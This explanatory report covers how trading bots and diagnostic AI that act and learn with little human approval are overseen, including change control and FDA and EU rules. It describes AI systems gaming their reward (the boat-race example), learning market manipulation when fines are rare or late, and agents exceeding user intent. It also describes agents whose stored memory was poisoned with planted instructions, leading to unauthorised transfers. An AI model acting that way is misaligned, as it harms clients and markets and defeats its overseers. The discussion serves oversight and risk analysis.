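# Overseeing trading bots and diagnostic AI that learn and act with little human involvement

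## What these systems are and what it means to oversee them

Automated trading systems are programs that choose what to buy or sell in a financial market and place the orders themselves. Diagnostic AI systems take medical data, such as a photograph of the back of the eye or a set of test results, and produce a finding about the patient. Both kinds of system have existed for decades, but they now do more of their work without a person approving each step, and some keep changing once in use. Overseeing such a system means knowing enough about it, and keeping enough control over it, to catch its mistakes and limit the harm they do.

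A trading bot and an eye-screening device both follow the same loop. Each takes in data, chooses an action, carries it out and receives some result. In some systems, the result changes how the system chooses next time.

*AI in Trading* (2026) follows an example trade through this loop. It was published by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry-led body that publishes standards for wholesale markets, where banks, funds and other institutions trade. In the example, a dealer quotes prices at which it will buy and sell currencies. Its system takes in market prices, the dealer's current holdings and written material such as news, which a large language model condenses into a signal. Language models are slow for this market, so the dealer keeps their output several steps away from any order. Other models then forecast prices, measure the risk of the dealer's position and estimate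 what a trade would cost. An execution algorithm uses all this to choose how, where and when to trade. Before the order leaves, automatic pre-trade controls, separate from the trading model, block it if it breaks a set limit on price, size or position. The dealer learns at once whether an order that passes has filled and at what price, and the models update on the live data.

An eye scan goes through the same stages more slowly. A person with diabetes comes to a clinic to be checked for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can lead to blindness. A staff member photographs both eyes. The software checks whether the pictures are good enough, looks for signs of disease, and tells the patient either to see an eye specialist or to come back for another check in a year. A false alarm is discovered when the patient gets a full examination, but if the software misses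 the disease, the patient goes home and the error goes unnoticed, perhaps until the next check or until their sight gets worse.

A trading firm learns what happened to every order and can see its profit or loss by the end of the day, while a clinic learns the true diagnosis mainly for the patients its software flagged. The firm's advantage is limited, because a profit does not prove that a trade was sensible or even legal.

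### Autonomy and adaptation

Autonomy is the extent to which a system carries out decisions without a person approving them. An adaptive system changes its behaviour after deployment, through retraining, continual learning or stored memory, whereas a locked model gives the same output for the same input until its maker releases a new version. A system can be highly autonomous without adapting, or can adapt while a person still approves every decision.

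| | Locked | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| **A person makes or approves the main decision** | A fixed-rule trading algorithm: a fund manager decides to buy a million shares, and the algorithm splits the purchase into small orders by a set formula | A price-forecasting model that a firm retrains on recent data: a person approves each new version, and a trader decides whether to act on the forecasts |
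| **The system acts without approval** | An eye-screening device that issues its result before any clinician has looked at the picture | A market-making agent that sets its own buying and selling prices and learns from its own trades |

The rows mark the ends of a scale. *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, by the Dutch markets regulator AFM, separates execution algorithms, which carry out an order that someone else decided on, from trading algorithms, which also make the investment decision. Both kinds can run on fixed rules. In one of AFM's examples, an algorithm forecasts a rise if the price has gone up more than 1% over the past ten seconds, and buys whenever the forecast is "up". This algorithm doesn't learn, but no person decides to buy, so it belongs in the same cell as the eye-screening device.

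Retraining similarly blurs the columns. The Dutch high-frequency trading firms that AFM surveyed in 2022 regularly updated their models' weights, the numbers that set how much each input counts, and each update could change how the algorithm behaved. Such a model is locked between updates but adaptive over the course of a year. When a human must approve each version, someone has the chance to test the new model before it acts. No one has that chance with the market-making agent in the last cell. To think through the risks of that case, FMSB describes a scenario in which two firms separately release learning agents into the corporate bond market, and each agent adjusts its prices and order sizes with little human input. FMSB reports no such arrangement in use.

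The columns matter to an overseer because a locked model stays the same after it is tested. Its test results can still become outdated through drift, which is a change over time in the incoming data, or in how the data relate to the right answer, that makes a model less accurate. In an adaptive system, the model itself also changes, so an earlier test may no longer describe it.

### Reinforcement learning and language-model agents

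Most of the machine learning that AFM found in 2022 was supervised learning. Engineers show a model many past cases with the right answers attached, such as the state of the market at one moment and the price a second later, and adjust it until its forecasts come close to those answers. The model only makes forecasts, and ordinary code written by a person turns them into orders.

Reinforcement learning trains a system without giving it the right answers. The system tries actions, in a simulator or a real market, and comes to favour those that earn more of the reward the designers chose, such as profit or low trading costs. AFM gives the example of a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell, whose algorithm must choose which of many price levels to use for its next order. If a buy order at the fifth-best level did most for profit in the past when the market was in its present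 state, the trained algorithm places its order there. If cancelling an order in some situation tended to precede a profitable session, the system will cancel more often in that situation. The programmers supply the list of possible actions but do not know in advance which one the system will take. A firm can lock the system after training or let it keep learning with real money.

A language-model agent is a large language model with tools, memory and permission to take actions such as placing trades or ordering medical tests. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, an executive at the US broker regulator FINRA, describes AI agents as systems that can plan and act towards a goal without predefined rules. Ruppert adds that agents may go beyond what the user intended and that their many-step reasoning can be hard to trace.

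The tools are mundane. *Trading with your agent* lists those that Robinhood, a US broker for private investors, first offered for share trading. One returns current prices for up to twenty shares, one simulates an order and returns warnings, and others place an order, cancel it or look up its status. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) gives "Buy $200 of Ford stock" as a typical simple instruction. To carry it out, the model can generate a request for the price, receive the answer as text, generate a request to place the order, and check that the order went through. A medical agent would use the same design with different tools, such as ones for opening a patient's record or requesting a blood test.

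These agents are hard to place in the table because they have memory. The language model may be locked, but the agent stores logs and messages and draws on them, so the same instruction can lead to a different action a month later. AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) describes academic work on cryptocurrency agents in which attackers planted instructions in this stored material without changing the model. An agent with a corrupted memory could then make unauthorised transfers, and the planted text continued to influence it over time.

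### Where the person stands

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. In after-the-fact review, people check some or all of a system's actions after they take effect.

One retail account can involve all of these. According to *Put institutional power to work*, Robinhood's product page for its agents, trade approvals are on by default, which puts the customer in the loop. Roberts instead describes approval as something customers can opt for, and the difference matters because many people never change a default. A customer who turns approvals off is on the loop, because customers receive an alert when their agent trades and can pause it at any time, according to Axios' *Robinhood launches AI stock trading and credit card* (2026). A customer who ignores the alerts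 and looks through the account history later is doing after-the-fact review.

In diagnosis, a radiologist who reads a scan with the help of software and signs the report is in the loop. Oversight of an eye-screening device that issues its own result happens mostly afterward, when specialists reread a sample of the images and compare their readings with the device's. On-the-loop oversight fits diagnosis less well because a finding comes out in one step, which leaves little to interrupt. But days or weeks usually pass between a finding and any treatment, so someone can still step in.

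Finance is generally moving away from human approval. According to a review for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, summarised in *FCA's Landmark AI Review Lands After the Agents Already Arrived* (Chmiel, 2026), people are expected to go from operating AI tools to setting limits and watching outcomes. *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* (Adoni, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, went further and called human-in-the-loop safeguards unrealistic at the speed of agentic trading. The Bank was considering kill switches, which cancel a system's open orders and stop it from sending more, and circuit breakers, which halt trading in a security or a whole market after a large price move. Breeden's point holds for fast trading, but an agent that buys a few shares every morning can wait for its owner's approval.

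### What an overseer needs

Whatever their role, the person overseeing the system needs to be able to see what it does, judge in time whether it is right, and stop it or undo what it did.

Seeing what a system did, and why, depends partly on records. Brokers and exchanges log orders in great detail, but no one can tell from an order alone why it was placed, and AFM warns that the reasons get harder to trace as models draw on more data feeds and keep adjusting. Christiana Aristidou, a lawyer whom Adoni interviewed, says a defensible record of an agent's trade would include the customer's original instruction, the data the agent had, the version that acted, and any warnings or blocks from the broker. Records are less of a problem in diagnosis, because the image and the result stay on file and any specialist can re-examine the image.

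Trading firms and their regulator disagree about how to judge a system. The firms in AFM's 2022 survey held that an algorithm should be judged by its orders, however it arrived at them. FMSB takes a similar view. It expects explanations of complex models to run into practical limits, so it says firms should put more effort into monitoring outputs and into independent controls. This is persuasive for price forecasts, which anyone can compare with the price a second later. AFM objected that when an algorithm seems to have caused disorderly trading, someone has to explain its behaviour before anyone can tell whether the trading was legitimate. That objection seems right for conduct, because the same cancelled order can come from an honest change of plan or from an attempt to mislead other traders. Monitoring outputs has a different problem in medicine. Someone has to know the right answer, and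 nobody knows it for most of the patients a screening device clears.

The time available for human oversight also varies widely. Some models in AFM's survey worked on market changes over millionths of a second, while a person needs several seconds just to read an alert. Robinhood's retail agents are much slower, but it still warns that AI-driven strategies may be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time". A specialist who rereads eye scans has days, and the danger there is that nobody picks out the scan that needs rereading.

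Stopping a system is easier than undoing its work. A kill switch prevents further orders, but a completed trade involves another party, so the firm can usually get out of it only by trading again at the current price. The firm can at least count that loss in money. Once someone finds a diagnostic mistake, a clinic can call back a patient whom the software wrongly cleared, but treatment may not restore sight lost in the meantime. A locked device will repeat its mistake on similar images until someone withdraws or corrects it.

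### What is in use in late 2026

Firms in wholesale markets mostly use AI for small tasks inside large automated systems. In February 2026 FMSB found, from discussions with its member firms, that the most common use was to produce inputs for conventional algorithms, such as forecasts of prices or trading volume. Some firms also used AI in the logic of the system itself, for example to choose which exchange to send an order to. FMSB knew of no generative AI in direct trading applications. It concluded that the systems are not fully autonomous, because human traders can intervene and the limits on orders are separate from the AI.

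FMSB's members run these systems and have an interest in the existing rules looking sufficient. But AFM, which supervises such firms, reached a similar, though weaker, conclusion in April. It said fully autonomous trading by AI agents was "not widespread" and typically remained subject to approvals and governance designed by people. In November, the professional traders in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) still expected to keep their jobs for a while, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships.

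A system that is "not fully autonomous" can still trade without a person approving each order. In FMSB's currency example, models update on live data, the execution step uses reinforcement learning, and automatic checks run before orders go out. In the terms used above, a human is on the loop, and pre-trade controls make the checks that a person would be too slow to make. The use of reinforcement learning is a change from 2022, when AFM found machine learning in 80 to 100% of the surveyed firms' algorithms for shares and futures, but no reinforcement learning in any of them.

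Retail brokers have moved faster. Chmiel cites a count of at least ten brokers and platform vendors that connected AI agents to live client accounts in the first half of 2026, before any regulator had written rules aimed at the practice. eToro began in March with accounts that cap the agent's budget. ThinkMarkets lets its agent place trades but not touch client funds. Most of the connections use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in late 2024 for linking language models to other software.

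Robinhood opened its platform to customers' own agents on 27 May. In late September it began offering all its roughly 29 million customers ready-made agents that run on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. By then, Roberts reports, more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents, and agents were "transacting" on the platform nearly 30 million times a day. That is about 200 times a day per account, which suggests that the figure includes price look-ups and other requests as well as orders. Customers can limit how much an agent trades at a time, and the agent has a separate account, so a failure need not affect the rest of their savings.

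In this arrangement, the customer is the overseer. Robinhood states that it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the outside agents that customers connect. Private investors have a spending limit, an approval button and a phone, but not the risk staff and separate layer of controls that a bank has. It is also not clear that the agents trade well. In recent public contests with real money, most of the leading models lost money, traded too much and reached very different decisions from the same instructions, according to Adoni.

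Medicine has nothing on that scale. Most diagnostic software assists a clinician, who looks at the same scan and remains responsible for the finding. A few systems do more on their own. LumineticsCore, which is used in the United States and does not learn from new cases, screens eye images for diabetic retinopathy without a clinician reading them, and a pilot in Utah allows an AI system to renew some prescriptions. Agents that order tests and work towards a diagnosis are known mostly from studies that compare them with physicians.

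## How a system changes after approval, and how changes are controlled

Approval is based on tests of a system at one point in time, but its behaviour can later change in three ways. In continual learning, the system adjusts itself after every result or small batch of results. In periodic retraining, engineers train a new version on recent data and release it, perhaps once a month. A language-model agent can also change through its stored memory, even though its model and version number stay the same.

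### Continual learning

Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, shows how quickly continual learning can overturn a test result. The system stores a value for every action in every situation it distinguishes, and usually takes the action with the highest value. After acting, it adjusts the value of what it just did:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here Q(s, a) is the stored value of action a in situation s, and r is the reward that followed. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action in the next situation, s′, and the discount factor γ sets how much that value counts. The part in brackets is the gap between the result and the stored estimate, and the learning rate α sets how much of that gap the system closes in one step.

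Suppose a trading system values "buy" at 1.0 and "hold" at 0.8 in some market situation. A tester sees it buy in that situation and approves it. The learning rate α is 0.1, and the discount factor γ is 0, so future rewards don't count. After approval, the system buys and gets a reward of −1. The value of "buy" falls to 1.0 + 0.1 × (−1 − 1.0) = 0.8, level with "hold". If it buys again and gets another −1, the value falls to 0.8 + 0.1 × (−1 − 0.8) = 0.62. "Hold" now has the higher value, so from then on the system holds in the situation where the tester saw it buy.

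Two losses in a row are not unusual for a strategy that makes money on average, but they may stop the system from buying again. It revises the value of "buy" only when it buys, and it now holds unless the value of "hold" drops below 0.62. Designers address this by having the system occasionally try a lower-valued action. As a result, a system learning in a live market sometimes places orders that it rates as inferior.

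A test result stays valid for longer when the learning rate is lower. At α = 0.01, the same reversal would take eleven losses in a row instead of two, but the system would also adapt more slowly when the market really changed. Large systems replace the table of values with a neural network, in which many situations share the same weights. An update after a loss in one situation can therefore change what the system chooses in another that nobody was watching.

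Medical devices mostly do not use continual learning. As of November 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale, had not approved any that learn continuously, according to the Norwegian Directorate of Health.

### Retraining on data the system has shaped

Periodic retraining lets people examine each version before release. But a new version's quality depends on its training data, and a system in use changes the data later used to retrain it. Suppose a hospital system that warns doctors about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, flags 100 patients who would all have developed sepsis without treatment. Doctors treat them early, and 70 never become septic. The records now contain 30 correct alerts and 70 that look false.

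A model retrained on those records learns that such patients have a 30% risk, although their risk without treatment was 100%, so it may stop flagging them. The alerts look less accurate in the data when doctors respond to them more effectively. Anyone who monitors the system by counting how many alerts came true will make the same mistake.

Hospitals can reduce the problem by recording who got treatment and when, or by asking clinicians to judge each alert on the evidence available at the time. Withholding alerts for a random group of patients would give cleaner data, but it is hard to justify when the disease can be fatal. In eye screening, clinics learn the true diagnosis mainly for the patients their software flagged. Missed cases may therefore enter the next training set as healthy eyes, and the new version can miss the same kinds of cases as the old one.

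In trading, feedback tends to make the model look more accurate than it is. When the model forecasts a price rise, the firm buys, and a large enough purchase pushes the price up, so the forecast appears correct in the data. Unlike the hospital, the firm can estimate the effect of its own orders and subtract it, because it knows exactly when and how much it bought.

### Memory

An agent's memory is usually just stored text. After a task, the software saves notes about what happened. Before the next task, it searches for relevant notes and adds them to the text that the language model receives. The model's weights don't change, but its output depends on everything in that text.

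Suppose a customer tells a trading agent to buy an index fund "when the market dips". In March the agent buys after a 2% fall, and the customer complains that this was too early. The agent saves a note, and in April it waits for a 5% fall. The change is useful, but a log that records only the model's name and version would not show it. The log would also miss differences between customers' agents, because each agent keeps its own notes. Testing one agent therefore reveals little about what the others have stored.

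An agent acts on false notes it has saved the same way it acts on true ones. A note may be wrong about a security, an earlier trade or what the owner approved, and it can lead the agent to make trades or transfers that the owner never wanted. An attacker may have planted the note, as in the cryptocurrency research that AFM described, or the agent may have misread a web page and saved its mistake.

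Change control has to treat the agent's memory as part of the version. A firm can record the date and source of every entry, restrict what the agent may store, and test the agent with its memory in place. It can also keep spending limits and approvals in separate software, where nothing in the memory can alter them.

### Locking, shadow running, staged release and rollback

The most basic control is to lock the model. A locked trading model cannot revise its strategy after two losses, and engineers can reproduce a fault by feeding in the same data. Locking does not address drift, however, so makers tend to lock one version, prepare its successor separately, and then deliberately swap them.

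Locking is harder when a product runs on another company's language model, because the supplier may change the model at any time. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps device makers with FDA applications, advises them in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) to negotiate advance notice of changes and "version pinning", which keeps the product on one version of the model.

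Before replacing the old version of a system, the maker can run the new one silently beside it. Both receive the same live data, but only the old version's output has any effect. In an eye clinic, specialists can then examine the images on which the two versions disagree. If the versions agree on 980 of 1,000 images, the specialists have 20 to examine, but they will miss any errors that both versions make on the other 980. A trading firm learns less from a silent run because the new version sends no orders, so nobody can be sure whether its orders would have filled or how other traders would have reacted.

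A staged release fills some of that gap. The trading firm lets the new version trade small amounts in a few securities and raises the limits as results come in. Collecting those results may take only days because the bot makes so many trades. A clinic has to wait longer. Suppose it screens 1,000 people, of whom 50 have the disease. If the old version's sensitivity (the share of people with a disease whom a test flags) is 90%, it misses about five. A new version with a sensitivity of 85% would miss seven or eight, and chance alone could easily produce that difference. The clinic would notice the difference only if all 1,000 people had a full examination.

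If the new version performs poorly, the maker can roll back to the old one, but only if someone has kept the old model and its settings. For an agent, someone must also have kept a dated copy of its memory, because the old model would repeat the fault if it used the same corrupted notes. Like a kill switch, rollback does not undo what the system has already done.

### Predetermined change control plans

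A maker of diagnostic software can carry out all these steps and still need the FDA's permission to release the result. In the United States, a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness normally requires a new application. This works for a device that changes every few years, but a maker that retrained its software every quarter could have to apply four times a year.

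Under a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes the intended changes in its original application, the FDA reviews them together with the device, and the maker can later carry them out without applying again. The FDA first described such a plan in a 2019 discussion paper (FDA, 2024). The first plans appeared as early as 2020, according to the law firm Covington's alert *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress gave the agency explicit authority for such plans only in late 2022.

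According to the Federal Register (2024) notice of the FDA's final guidance, a plan should contain the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. The example below shows what these three parts could look like for a hypothetical eye-screening device.

- **Planned changes.** The maker will retrain the software to accept pictures from a second model of camera.
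- **Test protocol.** The maker will test the new version on pictures from 500 patients whose data it has kept out of training, with specialists supplying the right answers. The protocol sets minimum scores for the new camera and allows no loss of accuracy on the old one. It also says how the maker will release the update and inform clinics.
- **Impact assessment.** The maker sets out the benefits and risks of the change, such as poorer results in patients with cataracts, and explains how the tests would reveal them. If the plan contains several changes, the maker also considers their combined effect.

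If the new version passes the test, the maker documents the result and releases it; otherwise, the maker cannot release it under the plan. The FDA has approved the method, but the maker applies it and wants the update to pass. The agency can inspect the records later, but patients may have been using the new version for months by then.

A plan cannot change what the device is for, so the eye-screening device could not become a glaucoma test this way. It also cannot contain a general promise to improve accuracy, because the FDA wants changes specific enough to test. Suitable changes include better performance on the existing task, new sources of input and limited extensions, for example to a particular group of patients. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) found that the final guidance hardly altered the types of change in the earlier draft, although it widened the scope from machine learning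 to AI in general. Changes outside the plan are subject to the ordinary rules, and the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a modification still needs a new submission, according to Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*.

These plans are optional and still uncommon. When the guidance became final in December 2024, the FDA's public list of AI devices had more than a thousand entries, and only a small minority had a plan. In April 2025 the manufacturers' trade association, AdvaMed, called the guidance "inconsistent with the statutory authority" for such plans (McCarty, 2025, *Advamed AI policy document criticizes FDA’s AI PCCP guidance*). The FDA issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), that August.

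### The European rules

European trading firms, by contrast, approve their own changes. Under RTS 6, the EU regulation that has applied to algorithmic trading since 2018, a firm must have a defined method for developing and testing an algorithm before deploying or substantially updating it. A person designated by senior management must authorise each release beforehand. The tests must show that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways, complies with the trading venue's rules, does not contribute to disorderly trading and keeps working in stressed markets. Most of this testing must take place in an environment separate from live trading. The firm records what each material change was, when it happened, who made it and who approved it.

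RTS 6 also requires "controlled deployment". The firm must set limits in advance on how many financial instruments the algorithm trades, on the price, value and number of its orders, on its positions, and on how many venues it sends orders to.

No regulator examines a new version of a trading algorithm before the firm uses it, so the firm can update in hours, while a device maker without a change control plan may wait months. The difference makes some sense because a trading firm bears most of the losses from its own mistakes, while a device maker's mistakes harm patients. But a faulty algorithm can disrupt the market for everyone else, and the person who authorises it works for the firm that hopes to profit from it.

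A system that learns continually fits these rules badly, because the regulation does not define a "substantial" update. If no single adjustment to the weights counts as substantial, small changes can add up to take the system far from its tested behaviour without triggering a new test, but if every adjustment counts, continual learning becomes impossible in practice. The firm must reassess its algorithms at least once a year, but that is a long interval for a system that may reverse a choice after two trades. The preset limits are more useful here, because a cap on positions works however the model has changed, and nobody has to predict the change. Diagnosis has no close equivalent, since a single wrong finding can do serious harm and no limit on volume prevents it.

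The EU AI Act addresses learning systems directly, but only those it classes as high-risk. Diagnostic software is generally high-risk if EU medical device law requires an outside body to assess it. Trading algorithms are not on the high-risk list. The Act's original timetable applied its duties for high-risk systems to medical devices from August 2027, but the European Commission proposed a delay in late 2025.

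Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after going on sale. Their makers must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, and must address any such feedback loops. The Act leaves the choice of remedy to the maker. A sepsis model that kept learning from the records of patients it had flagged would be a clear example. A market-making agent that learns from prices its own orders have moved has a similar loop, but the article does not cover it.

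Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, whenever someone substantially modifies a high-risk system. For systems that continue to learn, changes do not count as a substantial modification if the maker determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation at the first assessment. The documentation must also explain how the system will stay within the law as it changes.

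The European exception is close to the FDA's approach, and both depend on describing the change in advance. However, the European exception explicitly covers systems that keep learning. In principle, it could allow a device that adjusts itself within stated bounds, while American plans have so far suited updates that someone tests one at a time.

### Changes that nobody planned

A maker can plan for a new camera because it decides which cameras to support. It has much less warning if the supplier of its language model alters the model overnight, or if a new treatment changes how patients appear in the data. It also cannot list in advance every note an agent might save.

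Widening the plan does not solve this, because the FDA could not judge a plan that covered any change at all. The timing of tests is also a problem. US quality rules require device makers to do further verification when they change a design. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out that generative AI may change continuously or lose accuracy without any separate modification. The rules would not require a new test in that case, because the maker has not changed the design.

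On 18 August 2026 the FDA addressed these difficulties in a discussion paper about devices that use generative AI (models that produce open-ended output such as text). The agency stresses on its page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, that the paper is not guidance, proposes no policy change and does not settle whether the FDA has the legal power to take the steps discussed. Covington expects formal policy to take months or years.

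The FDA's paper on generative AI-enabled medical devices distinguishes updates by the device maker, continuing evolution of the model, and updates by an outside model developer, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Possible responses range from a note in the maker's own quality records to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect, with predetermined plans as one option in between. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) reports that the FDA also asks what should happen when a maker cannot fully specify future modifications. The FDA has not settled on an answer, but much of the paper points towards judging a device by what it can do and checking that again after it changes.

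#### The two-axis risk framework

How much evidence the FDA would want depends on how independently the software acts and how much harm would follow if someone relied on a wrong output. The least independent software only gives information, such as a score for the risk of heart disease. At the next level, it directs an action, for instance by telling a patient to seek emergency care. Above that, it takes actions under a clinician's supervision, and at the highest level it acts with full autonomy. The potential harm ranges from limited to severe.

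Innolitics reproduces some of the paper's examples. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low, while advice on adjusting an insulin dose ranks high, even though the software only provides information. Among autonomous actions, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

A device can also move along these axes while in use. A conversation may begin with general information and become more directive with each answer, so the FDA would assess realistic conversations as a whole. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make an answer less directive. To control changes, a maker therefore has to monitor what the software now does as well as how accurately it does it. The framework is still preliminary, and Covington notes that the paper does not specify how much scrutiny each region of the grid would bring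 or how the grid relates to the existing low-, moderate- and high-risk device classes.

#### Competency-style testing

The paper compares evaluating a generative device to training and licensing doctors, since neither can be tested on every case that might come up. The maker would instead put the finished product, not just the underlying model, through a broad set of tests. Innolitics lists ten elements, including recognising emergencies, staying within the device's purpose when a user tries to push it outside, expressing uncertainty, calculating doses, and answering consistently when a question is reworded. For agents, the tests would also cover planning, noticing when a tool has failed, and stopping for a human check before an irreversible step.

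The maker would then confirm the results in conditions closer to real care. It could use past patient data, a silent run in a working clinic, actors playing patients, or clinicians who judge the device's answers. Only some devices would need a prospective clinical study. The maker might compare the device with a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice".

Once the device is on sale, the maker can use the same tests as a baseline and rerun them after any change, including one it did not make or foresee. Innolitics suggested a version of this to the FDA in 2024, with a test that would run every night to detect if a cloud supplier had changed its model without notice.

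This improves on a list of planned changes, but it still requires foresight. Test writers have to think of the situations that matter, and a model can change in ways their questions don't cover. Public tests also become less useful over time, partly because later models may be trained on their questions. The FDA therefore also suggests having clinicians review samples of real outputs and watching for drift. Sampling can reveal problems that no one thought to test for, if they are common enough to appear in the sample.

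Few products have tested any of this. MedTech Dive wrote that no medical device on the market uses generative AI "in a regulated way". Innolitics points to a partial exception, an UpDoc product that the FDA cleared in December 2025. A language model conducts the conversation, but a fixed protocol operates underneath it. This limits the damage from an unexpected change in the model, because new wording in the conversation does not alter the protocol.

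#### Less evidence before sale, more afterwards

The paper's most contested idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before authorisation if the maker monitors the device closely afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, arguing that a study before sale covers only one version and one group of patients, may bankrupt a small company before it earns anything, and cannot reveal failures that appear only in use. Innolitics sells services to companies seeking to enter the market, so it would benefit from easier entry. But its point about versions is sound, because a model that changes three months after the study is no longer the version that was studied.

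But monitoring can reveal only errors that someone eventually recognises, and patients bear the risk in the meantime. The trade therefore looks reasonable for devices whose mistakes show quickly and do limited harm, but poor for autonomous screening. The FDA has long said that later data could make up for some uncertainty about a device's effectiveness, but in Lenz's experience it has been reluctant to accept this.

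### The replies

The FDA received more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports the two axes in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) but finds no consistent basis for placing a device on either. It asks for objective criteria and worked examples. It also warns against sharp boundaries, because makers would design their products to stay just inside a category instead of reducing the risk. Sharp boundaries could also cause trouble after an update, since a small change in how firmly a device's advice is worded might move it into a category for which nobody had tested it.

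The Chamber also objects to testing for "competency", which it thinks implies a general, human-like ability. It wants tests of particular tasks, such as gathering information or recognising when a patient needs urgent care, under the conditions in which the device will be used. Such tests are easier to define and to repeat after a change. But the FDA turned to broader testing because users can ask these devices almost anything, and a short list of tasks would leave more of the devices' behaviour unexamined. The FDA's ten elements already include many of the Chamber's tasks, so the two disagree less about method than their argument over the word "competency" suggests.

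Among other commenters, healthcare providers want developers to be accountable for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). That argument is hard to dispute for model updates, because a hospital usually cannot see when a supplier has made one. ATA Action, which lobbies for telemedicine, also called for manufacturer accountability, along with change control plans and joint federal and state "sandboxes" where companies could try products under relaxed rules (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*). Some lawyers doubt that the FDA has authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*.

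### Reaching patients before authorisation

While the FDA collects advice on the general idea, it is already letting a few devices reach patients first and gathering the evidence later. Under its *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, a US manufacturer can ask the agency not to enforce certain requirements, including authorisation before sale and possibly the rules on informed consent and ethics review in research. The device must serve patients in a linked Medicare payment programme for chronic conditions such as diabetes, high blood pressure, back pain and depression. The pilot covers digital health devices whether or not they use AI, and the FDA expects to take up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas.

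Several conditions limit the risk. The device must support clinician-supervised outpatient treatment and must not have the potential to cause serious harm. The manufacturer collects performance data and reports to the FDA periodically, for example every six months, on harmful events, new risks and progress. It is also expected to use the pilot data to apply for normal authorisation eventually.

The FDA announced the first participant in its TEMPO pilot, the glucose-monitor maker Dexcom, on 22 July 2026. Dexcom's programme gives patients who have or are at risk of diabetes tailored guidance and "AI insights", and is also meant to help screen for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes. According to the agency's notice, *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026), the FDA has not yet evaluated whether the devices are effective for the uses in the pilot. By early September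 the participants also included Cadence, Limbic and SonderMind, according to *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) on the health news site Yesil Science. The site reports criticism that the companies largely define their own safety boundaries.

Reports every six months should be enough to show whether patients' blood sugar or blood pressure is improving, because clinicians measure both routinely. They are less likely to reveal people whom a screening tool wrongly cleared, unless the manufacturer also tests a sample of everyone the tool cleared. The FDA's list of useful information for pilot applicants includes a plan for reducing risks and monitoring performance, goals for patient outcomes and a timetable for reports, but no change control plan. If a manufacturer updates its model during the pilot, the data it later submits will cover two different products, and the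 FDA will need to know which patients used which.

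## When a system learns a strategy nobody wanted

A system can learn a strategy its owner did not want even when its data is good, its updates are careful and its memory is clean. Training moves a system towards whatever earns the most reward, and the reward is a number that measures only part of what the owner wants. A trading firm wants to make a profit, stay within the law and keep its clients. If the reward counts only profit, nothing in training favours a legal strategy over an illegal one that earns slightly more.

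AFM uses the term "specification gaming" for behaviour that meets the stated target in a way the designers did not intend. Its example is a boat-racing game from an experiment that OpenAI published in 2016, though AFM credits Google DeepMind. The agent earned points for hitting targets along the course, and it learned to circle the same targets instead of finishing the race. The failure was obvious to anyone watching the screen, but in a market or a clinic the same kind of failure can look like good performance.

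### When manipulation pays

Suppose a trading system can choose between two strategies. The honest one earns 1.0 per round. The manipulative one earns 1.3, but carries a 10% chance of a fine of 2. The expected values are:

honest: 1.0

manipulative: 1.3 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.1

A system that estimates both averages correctly will manipulate. Honesty is more profitable only if the expected fine exceeds the extra profit of 0.3 from manipulation. With a 10% chance of a fine, the fine must therefore be above 3. If the regulator caught 20% of cases, any fine above 1.5 would be enough.

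*Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order-Driven Markets* (Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang, 2020) finds the same trade-off in a mathematical model of an investor selling shares. The investor can spoof by placing orders to mislead other traders about supply or demand, and does so less as the fine for spoofing rises.

That investor takes the fine into account from the start, whereas a learning system learns only from the rewards it receives during training. If a firm trains the system in a simulator with no regulator, the system is never fined, and manipulation appears to be worth the full 1.3. In a real market the fine may come years later, when nobody can connect it to a particular order. The discount factor γ in the Q-learning formula reduces the effect of late fines further. With γ at 0.99, a fine that arrives 1,000 steps after the trade counts for less than a ten-thousandth of its size. A penalty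 that would deter a manager may therefore have no effect on what the system learns.

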